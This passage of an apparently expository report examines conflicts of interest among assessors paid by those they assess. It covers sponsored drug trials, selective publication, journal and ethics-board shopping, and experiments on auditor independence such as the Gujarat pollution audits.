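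Sponsors commonly have this kind of control. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, compared the protocols and published reports of 69 company-sponsored trials in *The Lancet*. In 64 of them, the sponsor could influence the publication through a co-author or a right to approve, review or comment on the paper. Just over half of the papers acknowledged help from a medical writer the sponsor provided or paid for. Another 12 trials seemed independent of the companies that funded them, but in four, the sponsor had a part in writing the report according to the protocol and none according to the paper.

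These figures measure how often sponsors had a chance to influence a paper, not how often they distorted one. A professional writer may make a paper clearer, and a company statistician may catch an error, as one tried to do in Study 329. The risk of distortion is greatest when one company controls the data, the draft and the choice of journal, because outsiders cannot easily notice what is missing.

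Publication planning can also make one result look like several. Smith describes how companies publish favourable results more than once, often in profitable journal supplements, and combine results from different hospitals in different ways. An editor may see only one of these papers and find nothing wrong with it. An outsider usually has to ask the authors for patient-level data to discover that two papers describe some of the same patients.

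The same company and agency worked on another disputed paper, about paroxetine for bipolar disorder. Amsterdam and McHenry write in *The Paroxetine 352 Bipolar Study Revisited* that peer reviewers rejected the paper before the American Journal of Psychiatry accepted it, and that most of the named authors had not reviewed any drafts. Two of the named authors denied the ghostwriting charge in Scientific American's *Paxil Study under Fire for Bias, Exaggerated Anti-Depression Effects*. One of them said he had travelled from Boston to Philadelphia to write the first draft with a colleague. As with Study 329, people who worked on the same paper give incompatible accounts of who wrote it, and a journal editor has little chance of finding out which account is true.

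### A verdict the journal has not withdrawn

An editor who learns that a paper is misleading can correct or retract it. JAACAP has had reason to consider doing so since at least 2003, when it published a critical letter from Jureidini and a colleague. In 2007 its editor, Mina Dulcan, told the BBC that she did not regret publishing the paper and that it had led to useful discussion. When McHenry asked the editors about the company's part in the article, they replied that without a specific accusation of fraud, "it is not the role of scientific journals to police authorship".

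In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil charges, some of which concerned paroxetine. The US government alleged, among other things, that the company had helped to prepare and distribute a misleading journal article (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). Brown University still declined to support a retraction, telling The Brown Daily Herald (2013) that it had thoroughly reviewed Keller's role more than a decade earlier.

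The most thorough check came in 2015, when Jureidini, Healy and others reanalysed the trial in the *BMJ*. They had access to 77,000 pages of anonymised patient records, according to Gizmodo's *Judge Kills Lawsuit Against Infamous Study That Might Have Increased Teen Suicides* (2026). They found that paroxetine was no better than placebo and that it had caused a clinically significant increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Some of the researchers had criticised the original paper for years, which is a reason to check their judgments about individual cases. But the company's own report also shows that the drug failed on the planned outcomes, so that finding does not depend on their judgments.

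The journal's owner, the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, responded that opinions in the journal were those of the authors and not necessarily those of the academy or the editors, according to MDedge. This common disclaimer leaves out the credibility a journal gives a paper by accepting it. The journal's name on the reprint was useful enough to the sales staff without the academy's endorsement of paroxetine.

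Murgatroyd sued the academy and its publisher, Elsevier, in September 2025, arguing that they were selling a deceptive product. The article cost up to $41.50 to download. On 30 September the journal attached an expression of concern, a notice alerting readers to doubts while a review continues. The journal did not specify the doubts in the notice. The academy told Retraction Watch that this was an interim measure but would not discuss the review.

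In March 2026 a judge dismissed the lawsuit without ruling on whether the article was accurate. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that the judge found Murgatroyd had not plausibly shown that the article was a consumer good under the law cited in the suit. Murgatroyd's *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation* (2026) asked the US National Library of Medicine to reconsider whether to index the journal. Healy writes that the academy then sought more than $100,000 in legal fees from Murgatroyd, which the court refused. As of mid-July 2026, the journal had not retracted the paper.

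Standard & Poor's lost a line of business when it withdrew a doubtful rating, while JAACAP kept a doubtful paper for 25 years and went on selling it. Neither case gives assessors much encouragement to correct themselves. Editors may also fear a lawsuit. Healy argues that a retraction is hardest when a company and many authors share responsibility for a paper, because any author or university could claim unfair treatment. This would help explain JAACAP's delay even if the income from downloads had no influence.

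### Gabapentin and the choice between regulators and journals

Gabapentin, sold as Neurontin, is an epilepsy drug that doctors also prescribed for pain, migraine and bipolar disorder. Its makers, Parke-Davis and later Pfizer, could seek approval for these uses from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or publish trials and hope that doctors would prescribe the drug without approval. Internal marketing assessments recommended the second course for several uses, as Vedula, Goldman and colleagues (2012) show in *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*. The companies were shopping between the FDA, which can demand the full data from a trial, and journals, which usually see only a manuscript.

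The same documents include an email from 2000 about a trial with disappointing results in patients with pain from diabetic nerve damage. In it, a Pfizer employee suggested limiting the harm by delaying publication as long as possible and choosing carefully where the paper would appear. A medical writing agency was to prepare the paper, and the company did not intend to let the lead investigator write it himself.

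*Outcome Reporting in Industry-Sponsored Trials of Gabapentin for Off-Label Use* (Vedula, Bero and colleagues, 2009) examined internal documents for 20 trials, 12 of which had been published. In 8 of the 12, the primary outcome in the paper differed from the one in the protocol. Of the 21 primary outcomes in those 12 protocols, the papers omitted 6 and presented 4 as secondary. Of the 28 primary outcomes in the papers, 12 were new. When a trial had failed on its planned primary outcome, the companies either did not publish it in full or published it with a different primary outcome.

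These documents also came from a lawsuit, and one of the researchers had been a paid expert for the people suing Pfizer. Pfizer denied manipulating the research. But others can easily repeat the comparison of protocols with papers, and it doesn't require guessing what an employee meant in an email. Researchers can have a good scientific reason to change an outcome, such as a better measure becoming available during the trial. That explanation is hard to believe for the whole group, since none of the failed primary outcomes appeared as the main result of a full paper.

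### A journal made for a sponsor

Merck paid for a journal to do some of its marketing in Australia, so it did not need to find a lenient one. An Elsevier subsidiary published the *Australasian Journal of Bone and Joint Medicine* from 2002 to 2005. It looked like an ordinary medical journal and had an honorary editorial board, but it consisted mostly of reprinted or summarised articles, many of them favourable to Merck's drugs, and did not disclose Merck's funding. In one issue, 21 of the 29 articles concerned the painkiller Vioxx or the bone drug Fosamax, according to evidence from an Australian lawsuit over Vioxx that Grant (2009) reported in *The Scientist*.

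Elsevier admitted that its Australian office had produced six such publications for drug companies, and called the practice unacceptable. The selection of articles was deceptive because readers would assume that an independent editor had chosen them for their importance, when the publisher had assembled them for a company that wanted to sell two drugs. The articles themselves were not necessarily false, since many had already passed peer review elsewhere.

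The case may also show the limits of sponsoring a journal. A sponsored journal has no reputation of its own, so it can impress only readers who don't look closely. JAACAP's acceptance of Study 329 helped GSK more because the journal had many other authors and readers, most of whom had no connection to the company. A company that wants to persuade specialists will therefore usually prefer a respected journal it can mislead over an obscure one it controls.

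### Shopping for an ethics board

In the United States, if one commercial ethics board refuses to approve a trial, the company can take it to another.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested three commercial ethics boards for *Human Subjects Research* (2009). Its staff invented a medical device company and a gel that surgeons would pour into a patient's abdomen after an operation to prevent scar tissue, then sent the boards a proposed study of the gel. Two boards rejected the study as unsafe. The third, Coast IRB, approved it unanimously. Coast accepted a false statement that the FDA had cleared the gel and did not discover that the company did not exist.

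Coast objected that the investigators had deceived it, which was true, but the other two boards had received the same proposal. The test shows that boards can disagree about an obviously risky study, which is all a company needs to gain from shopping. Three boards are too few to show how many would approve a dangerous study. Coast stopped reviewing new studies after the test became public and later closed.

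A simple remedy would be to make companies tell each board about earlier refusals. The inspector general of the US health department recommended this in 1998, after hearing of sponsors and researchers who had moved to a second board without telling it about the first one's objections. The FDA asked for public comments on a possible rule in 2002 and abandoned the idea in January 2006. It concluded from the comments that such shopping either did not happen or was too small a problem to justify a rule.

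The FDA had some reason to be cautious. A researcher may change boards because the first is slow, lacks expertise or has misread the proposal, and a second board that hears of a refusal may copy it without thinking. But the comments were poor evidence that shopping was rare, because many of the people the FDA asked wouldn't have known about an earlier refusal unless someone had told them.

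## Statistical studies of drug trials and where they are published

Researchers have compared hundreds of trials that no court examined to find out how common cases like Study 329 and the gabapentin trials are. A drug company that wants US approval must register with the FDA every trial it intends to rely on, say in advance how it will analyse the data, and submit the results. The FDA's files therefore contain many results that never appeared in a journal.

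Journal shopping concerns only a company's choice of where to send a paper. By then, the company has designed the trial, chosen what to compare its drug with, and decided which results to report and whether to submit a paper at all.

### The same drugs with different sponsors

Company-sponsored studies report favourable results more often than other studies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined evidence from 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked, so if 50% of independent studies reported this, about 64% of sponsored ones would. They were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Differences in study quality, as measured by the usual checks, did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies were somewhat better at blinding (keeping patients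 and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment), but their conclusions matched their results less often.

These figures compare studies of different products, so the gap could arise because companies pay for trials of promising drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this problem by comparing trials of the same drugs that had different sponsors. It covers 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. For example, Wyeth, the maker of Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials that compared it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

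Paroxetine, the drug in Study 329, illustrates the calculation. In trials that its maker sponsored, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded to treatment, compared with 31% of those on a placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a difference of 2 points. The difference was therefore 14 points larger in the sponsored trials. Across all the drugs, a drug's average advantage over the placebo, or over the weakest drug in the trial, was 49% larger when its own maker was involved.

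Sponsorship was not assigned at random, and sponsored trials tended to come about four years earlier than the others. When Oostrom allowed for the time since a drug's approval, the effect of sponsorship shrank by about a sixth. The effect was not statistically significant for antipsychotics alone, which made up a quarter of the data. But it was about twice as large, in percentage terms, when Oostrom left out trials with no company involved. A commercial motive would explain this, because a rival company gains if the drug looks bad, while a university or government agency has no such interest.

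### Choosing the comparison

Oostrom found that sponsors tested their drugs against weaker competitors than other researchers did. Suppose 50% of patients respond to a new drug, 45% respond to one older drug and 35% to another. The company can report a lead of 15 percentage points instead of 5 by testing its drug against the weaker of the two, and every number in the paper will be correct. An editor can see which comparison the company chose and may object, but can't make the company run a different trial.

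The 49% figure does not include this advantage, since it comes from trials that compared the same drugs. Oostrom also checked whether sponsors gained from other design features, such as the dose, the length of the trial and the age, sex and initial condition of the patients. These explained an estimated 4% of the sponsorship effect, though the range of uncertainty extended to 45%. The data did not cover some things that a company could influence, such as how closely staff monitored the patients.

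The choice of patients can affect a trial's result as much as the choice of competitor. In 1996 a review without company funding concluded that the herbal remedy St John's wort worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later backed a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. Critics quoted by Oostrom said the trial's patients were so seriously depressed that even the herb's strongest supporters would not have expected it to help them. Among other complaints, Pfizer's researchers said patients in the earlier trials may have been able to guess their treatment. Both sides' criticisms were reasonable, which makes this kind of bias hard to prove.

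### Trials the FDA saw and doctors did not

For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. They looked for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the company when they found none. They treated the first result presented in an article as its apparent main finding, and compared it with the FDA's judgment on the outcome the company had chosen in advance. The trials that the FDA judged "questionable" had mostly failed on that outcome but done well on several others.

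| FDA's judgment | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA's judgment | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of those published in journals appeared positive. Unpublished trials and misleading articles contributed about equally to the difference. If every article had agreed with the FDA, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have appeared positive. The 11 misleading articles raised that share to 94%.

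Most of the 11 articles clearly presented the trial as positive, though that judgment is partly a matter of opinion. Nine left out the failed main outcome altogether, and the other two gave it less prominence than a better result. Selective reporting also occurs outside antidepressant research. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) found examples in 40 medical conditions. It cites comparisons in which 40% to 60% of papers had added, dropped or changed a main outcome since the protocol.

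The journals also exaggerated how well the antidepressants worked. Turner and colleagues measured the gap between drug and placebo in standard deviations of the patients' scores. It was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was about a third too high. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 8 points, the gap would be 3.3 points instead of 2.5. The drugs still worked better than the placebo, but the lower figure could reasonably change the decision of a doctor weighing a modest benefit against side effects.

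Reporting later improved. In an update, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals published all 15 positive trials as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 were published as negative, 6 went unpublished, and the company combined the other 2 in a single article with a positive result. The share of negative trials with an accurate article had risen from 11% (on a slightly revised count of the older trials) to 47%, and articles exaggerated the drugs' benefit half as much as before. Between the two groups of approvals, journals and the US Congress began to require public registration of trials, which probably helped.

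The combined article shows how a company can publish a failed trial without making the failure obvious. Neither of the two desvenlafaxine trials had found a significant benefit. Turner and colleagues calculated that pooling alone would not have produced a significant result. The article got one by also using a different method to account for patients who had dropped out. It put the pooled result in the abstract and did not give the separate results until the fifth page of the results section.

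Five of the six missing trials concerned one drug, vilazodone. The FDA had seven trials of it, but a doctor searching the journals would have found only two, both positive. A company could defend some of these omissions, because several of the missing trials had tested doses that the FDA did not clearly approve. When the researchers counted only clearly approved doses, the exaggeration for the newer drugs fell to about zero. Journal articles accurately reported all the trials of the two most recent drugs. With only four drugs in the group, one or two companies' publication policies could account for much of the remaining bias.

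Oostrom used unpublished trials to estimate how much of the sponsorship effect came from non-publication. Adding the 77 that were available reduced the effect by 20%. But many more were probably missing, since the data contained results for only 23% of a set of 163 registered antidepressant trials. If each unpublished trial in the data stood for four real ones, the effect would fall by about 50%. If the published trials also had three missing counterparts each, it would fall by about 90%. Both estimates are rough because they assume that the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones researchers have found. Even by the lower estimate, non-publication matters much more than the features of trial design that Oostrom could measure.

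### Rejected or never submitted

In 2008 Turner and colleagues could not tell whether negative trials went unpublished because companies had not submitted them or because journals had rejected them. If journals had rejected most of them, editors would share much of the blame.

The best direct evidence on why studies go unpublished comes from a follow-up of studies that US ethics boards had approved. McGauran and colleagues report that journals had rejected only 6 of the 124 that remained unpublished. In surveys, researchers with unpublished studies most often said that they had not submitted a paper because the results were negative or because they lacked the interest, time or money.

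Editors may still have influenced some of these decisions. Researchers who expect a journal to reject a negative trial may not write it up, and such trials don't appear in any count of rejections. But a company that has paid for a large trial can easily afford to pay someone to write the paper, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for a company than for a busy hospital doctor.

Studies also go unpublished for reasons other than commercial interest. In *Industry sponsorship and publication bias among animal studies*, Anglemyer, Krauth and Bero (2015) examined animal experiments with statins, which lower cholesterol, and found clearer signs of missing studies in research without company funding, although there were few company-funded experiments for comparison. They suggest that a company wants accurate results from animals before it pays for human trials, while academics gain most from publishing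 striking findings. On this view, companies have most reason to hide results once the audience is doctors and regulators.

### What editors accept

van Lent, Overbeke and Out (2014), in *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias*, gained access to the submission records of the *BMJ* and seven specialist journals. Among almost 16,000 papers submitted between 2010 and 2012, they found 472 on randomised drug trials. The journals accepted 20.9% of those with positive results and 20.5% of those with negative results. Allowing for the size of the trial, its sponsor and several other factors made no difference. Positive trials made up 61% of the papers submitted and 61% of the papers accepted, so for this group of journals the selection had already taken place.

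Acceptance rates varied between journals. The *Annals of the Rheumatic Diseases*, which published a third of the accepted papers, accepted 68% of the positive trials and 42% of the negative ones. Six of the other seven journals accepted negative trials more often than positive ones. The numbers for each journal are small, and the overall result is compatible with a moderate preference for either positive or negative trials.

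Equal acceptance rates for positive and negative papers do not show that editors caught misleading ones, because the researchers classified each trial by the main outcome reported in the manuscript. If a company had replaced a failed outcome with a successful one and the paper did not disclose the change, the researchers would have counted the trial as positive.

Sponsorship made more difference to acceptance than results did. The journals accepted 40% of the trials with a company sponsor and 13% of those with no company involvement. Much of this gap disappeared after van Lent and colleagues allowed for other features, such as whether a trial had more than 100 patients or took place at several hospitals, and what remained could have been due to chance. But sponsored trials kept a significant advantage when the researchers compared accepted papers with those that editors had rejected without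 peer review. The sponsored trials may have been better in ways the researchers did not measure, or editors may have found them attractive for other reasons.

Those other reasons include money and citations. Lundh, Barbateskovic and colleagues (2010), in *Conflicts of Interest at Medical Journals*, asked six leading general medical journals how much of their income came from industry. *The Lancet* replied that it had sold 11.5 million reprints in 2005 and 2006, which brought in 41% of its income. The *BMJ* sold fewer than a million, which brought in 3%. The four American journals would not give figures, although journals routinely ask authors to disclose their financial interests. One of the four, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*), had sold Merck about a million reprints of a single trial of the painkiller Vioxx.

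Company-funded trials also raise a journal's impact factor, the average number of citations in a given year to the papers it published in the two years before. In 2007, *NEJM* trials funded only by industry received an average of 82 citations each, compared with 47 for trials with no industry funding. When Lundh and colleagues excluded trials with full or partial industry funding, the impact factor fell by 15% for the *NEJM*, 6% for *The Lancet* and 1% for the *BMJ*. Industry-funded trials are often large and concern widely used drugs, so doctors would cite many of them anyway, but companies also promote them by handing out reprints and seeking media attention.

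Even editors who don't handle the accounts have reason to care about this income, because a journal that loses money may have to dismiss staff. Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, has described companies offering to buy large numbers of reprints, and sometimes threatening to withdraw a paper if the reviewers were too critical. That threat resembles a client's threat to dismiss its auditor. Still, Lundh and colleagues could not tell whether the money had changed any editor's decision. The *NEJM* has the highest impact factor, and it may publish many industry trials simply because it receives more of them.

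Their figures weaken the reassuring result from the eight journals. Van Lent and colleagues asked six major general journals to take part, and only the *BMJ* agreed. Five of the seven specialist journals had the same publisher. So some of the best evidence of editors' fairness comes largely from a group whose main journal had little to gain from reprints or industry citations. *The Lancet* and the *NEJM* have much more to gain, and a similar study of their submissions would be a better test of that fairness.

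### Whether companies find lenient journals

A company can send a rejected paper to another journal, but most published papers appear in the first journal they are sent to. *Flows of Research Manuscripts Among Scientific Journals Reveal Hidden Submission Patterns* (Calcagno, Demoinet and colleagues, 2012) found that this was true of about 75% of articles in 923 biology journals. The researchers had emailed authors about more than 215,000 articles and received the submission history of about 80,000, according to McGill University's *Study of research-paper submissions sheds new light* (2012).

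The Scholarly Kitchen's *Mapping the Flow of Rejected Manuscripts* (2012) reports that rejected papers tended to move to journals with slightly lower impact factors, as one would expect if authors aim high and then settle for the next best. Once published, these papers received more citations than others in the same journal and year that had been submitted there first. Calcagno thought the most likely reason was that comments from editors and reviewers, and the extra work, had improved them. Papers first sent to a better journal may also have been stronger from the start. Under either explanation, the typical resubmission does not look like an attempt to get a bad paper past a weaker editor.

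The survey is not a good test of what drug companies do, because it covered biology in general and included only papers that were eventually published. A high success rate at the first journal is also compatible with shopping, since a company that knows which editors are lenient can submit to one of them first. Calcagno and colleagues did not measure leniency, and citations are a poor substitute because a misleading paper on a popular drug can be cited many times.

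These studies show that most of the selection happens before submission, when a company chooses the comparison, the outcomes to report and the trials to write up. A conscientious editor may then see nothing wrong with the paper, so the company has little need to find a lenient journal, and the studies do not show drug companies doing so. The closest equivalent to rating shopping in this field is to run several trials and publish the ones with good results. Vilazodone's two published successes and five unpublished failures fit that description, whatever the company's reasons for leaving the five out.

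Companies still have many opportunities to make these choices. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* describes a study of 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018. Companies funded 68% of them, and company analysts worked on 47%.

There is better evidence that companies choose journals for their marketing value, which is the other part of the definition of journal shopping. They buy hundreds of thousands of reprints of a single article from a famous journal. *The Lancet* and the *NEJM* also reject most of what they receive, so a company that wants to impress doctors has reason to try a strict journal first, as Lerner and Tirole's model predicts for sponsors who face a sceptical audience. Publication planning also seems to be common, according to *A portrait of commissioned literature* (May 2026), which studied documents that hired communication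 firms had used to track articles about a client's product. It found that a few drug companies gave most of this work to a small number of firms, but could not confirm how the arrangements worked without seeing the contracts.

The evidence for journal shopping as a search for leniency therefore comes mainly from individual records, such as those of Study 329. Researchers have not ruled out that the practice is common. A direct test would take papers that one journal had rejected for a specific fault, find where they later appeared and check whether the authors had corrected it. The 373 drug trial papers that the eight journals in van Lent and colleagues' study rejected would have been a good place to start. Journals have the reviewers' comments, and Calcagno's survey suggests that many authors are willing to say where else they sent a paper.

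## Experiments on assessors who depend on their clients

In the statistical studies, companies chose their own assessors, so researchers had to estimate what a different assessor would have concluded. An experimenter can randomly decide which assessors depend on their clients. Hidden differences between companies should then average out, so if the two groups of assessors reach different verdicts, the cause is either the dependence on clients or chance.

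### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with working auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants in the study had to hire and pay a private firm to do it. The firm's staff visit three times a year, measure pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

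The regulators, auditors and plant representatives that the researchers spoke to all considered the audits unreliable, although the rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

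The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the usual arrangement. The researchers assigned each of the others a randomly chosen auditor, whom the plant had to accept. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges that did not audit plants of this kind made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

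Late in the second year, the colleges also checked plants audited under the usual arrangement, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants kept dust and soot from their boiler chimneys within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% of them above it. The auditors' figures clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Arrangement | Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | Colleges' readings just below the limit |
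|---|---|---|
| Usual | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

The colleges did not find the auditors' cluster of readings just below the limit. They would have found it if the cluster came from plants doing only as much as the law required. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges found. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a narrow pass than to measure how clean a plant really was.

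Across all the pollutants, 29% of the readings under the usual arrangement falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new arrangement cut this figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

This was not simply because more honest firms joined the scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. Under the new arrangement, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit. The researchers had less data for comparing each firm's readings directly with the colleges', and in that comparison the difference within firms could have been due to chance.

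Plants under the new arrangement polluted less in response. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the usual arrangement. Part of this difference depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the usual group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when pollution was less than 50% above the limit.

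Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the new arrangement got all the parts together. There were too few plants to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would have worked alone. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If plants choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checks. And a randomly assigned auditor cannot do the work if the fee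 doesn't cover it. A regulator that copied only one part, whether for factories or for AI evaluators, might therefore gain little.

Auditors under the new arrangement became eligible for a bonus for accuracy only in the second year. The pollution they reported then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the earlier trend, with no similar jump under the usual arrangement. The bonus probably caused this, but all the auditors in the scheme became eligible at the same time, so another change between the two years could be responsible.

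The higher basic fee alone is unlikely to explain the auditors' honesty. The researchers estimated that an auditor who began to do the work properly spent about 26,000 rupees more per plant but received only 21,000 more.

Laboratory experiments let researchers change one rule at a time. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) set up experimental markets with different rules about who could hire and fire the auditor. They could directly observe when an auditor gave up its independence, which is nearly impossible in a real audit. Auditors did so less often when investors could hire and fire them than when managers could.

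This supports the idea behind independent audit committees, which choose the auditor on the shareholders' behalf. But real shareholders do not always want a strict auditor. Someone who plans to sell shares next month may gain as much as the managers do if the auditor omits a going-concern warning.

*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* reports a more recent experiment that separated the effect of choosing an auditor from the effect of paying one. Participants played auditors who assessed suppliers' social responsibility for the companies that buy from them. The participants were more lenient when the supplier had both chosen and paid them, especially when the information they saw suggested bad practices. Those whom the supplier had paid but not chosen were no more lenient than the others.

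If this holds outside the laboratory, a regulator could take away a client's choice of assessor but still let the client pay, which would be much easier than setting up a central fund. The result fits Magee and Tseng's model, because a client that cannot choose its auditor cannot threaten to take its fees elsewhere. But a client that pays directly can still pay late, dispute the bill or offer something extra. The payments in Gujarat came from a central pool, so that experiment does not show whether random assignment would have worked as well if the plants had paid.

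### Bias that the assessor does not notice

Some assessors may sincerely believe a verdict that suits their client, unlike auditors who knowingly report measurements they never took. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people can set a client's interests aside when they try.

Their first experiment used 139 auditors from one of the Big Four firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a sports retailer sold memberships lasting one year, three years or a lifetime, and counted all $1.28 million of the fees as income for the current year. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor considering buying into it. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time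 and the second group 21%.

The auditors were only imagining their clients, and they had reason to be careful because all had recently come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse, and the consent form stated that the study was about auditor independence and bias. A real client might therefore have a larger effect. But a difference of this size would arise by chance about 4% of the time, so the evidence is not overwhelming. The auditors working for the company also valued the disputed items more favourably, but the paper's statistics for this result are inconsistent, so it adds little.

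The second experiment tested whether paying advisers for accuracy could remove the bias. Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people, mostly in their twenties, and put them in groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a company, each with an adviser. The advisers first reported to their clients. They then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and advisers earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of that figure.

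Both groups of advisers read the same information about the company, but the sellers' advisers privately estimated that it was worth $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. Some advisers earned a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for future business from the client, but these differences had no significant effect on their private estimates. Even the advisers on a fixed fee leaned towards their client, although they had nothing to gain by it.

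Most advisers realised that their role had affected them, but not by how much. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by an average of $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, 57% of the advisers bet that their private estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% were right. Getting to know the client beforehand made no clear difference to the bias.

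These results suggest that professionals who say they are aware of a conflict of interest and don't let it affect their judgment may be sincere but wrong. The advisers knew about the conflict, had been told to ignore it and would have earned more by doing so. Moore and colleagues also doubt that harsher penalties for fraud would help much, since penalties cannot deter people from a bias they don't notice. An earlier paper, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals can become compromised without realising it.

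This evidence has limits. An adviser to a buyer is supposed to take sides, unlike an auditor, who is supposed to be neutral from the start. The advisers had also just given their clients an estimate, and some may have repeated it privately to appear consistent. An extra $3 is a weak incentive for accuracy, and nobody in the experiment risked a lawsuit or a lost licence.

The experiment on social audits points to a different mechanism. Auditors chosen by a supplier seem to have returned the favour by reporting more leniently than their own beliefs justified, since there was no sign that they thought better of the supplier. In Gujarat, too, much of the false reporting looks deliberate, and it fell sharply when the incentives changed.

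The two kinds of bias probably occur in different work. A pollution reading comes from an instrument, so an auditor who measures honestly has little room for wishful thinking, and a second person can check the result. An auditor has to use judgment to decide whether a troubled retailer will survive the year, and one who hopes to keep the client may come to find the managers' forecasts convincing. Bonuses and repeat checks should work well against invented measurements, but they are less likely to correct a judgment that is sincere but biased. Keeping the assessor from becoming attached to the client is better protection against that.

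### How far the results carry over

Financial audits and drug trials are harder to check than pollution audits. A college in Gujarat could repeat a pollution reading within days, at small cost. A second firm repeating a company's financial audit would have to go through the same books, and might honestly disagree with the first. A large drug trial can take years, so nobody can routinely run it again to check the sponsor's version.

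Random assignment would also cost more in finance, because a new auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years in such fields. This would keep most of the benefit, since the client still couldn't dismiss a strict auditor early, but it would give the auditor and client more time to become friendly.

The large accounting firms have more to lose from a scandal than a small environmental auditor in Gujarat, so they may falsify less under the usual arrangement, leaving less for a reform to correct. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in concentrated markets, but cite recent US history as evidence that a few large firms do not keep reporting reliable without oversight. Parts of the financial market also resemble Gujarat's. BF Borgers, for example, sold deficient audits to hundreds of public companies.

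The laboratory studies leave out the organisation around the assessor. The advisers in Moore and colleagues' study worked alone, while an audit partner has colleagues who may object, as Carl Bass did at Andersen. A reviewer who never deals with the client could catch a bias that the partner doesn't notice. But Enron got Bass removed, so this protection also depends on keeping the client from influencing the reviewers.

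These experiments resemble the drug industry even less. None tested how a journal behaves when it hopes to sell reprints, or how scientists write up a trial when the sponsor holds the data. The results make it plausible that editors and scientists in these positions can be biased without knowing it. But they are little evidence of how much of the bias in published trials arises this way, especially since companies do most of their selecting before an editor sees anything.

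### Whether doctors discount company-funded trials

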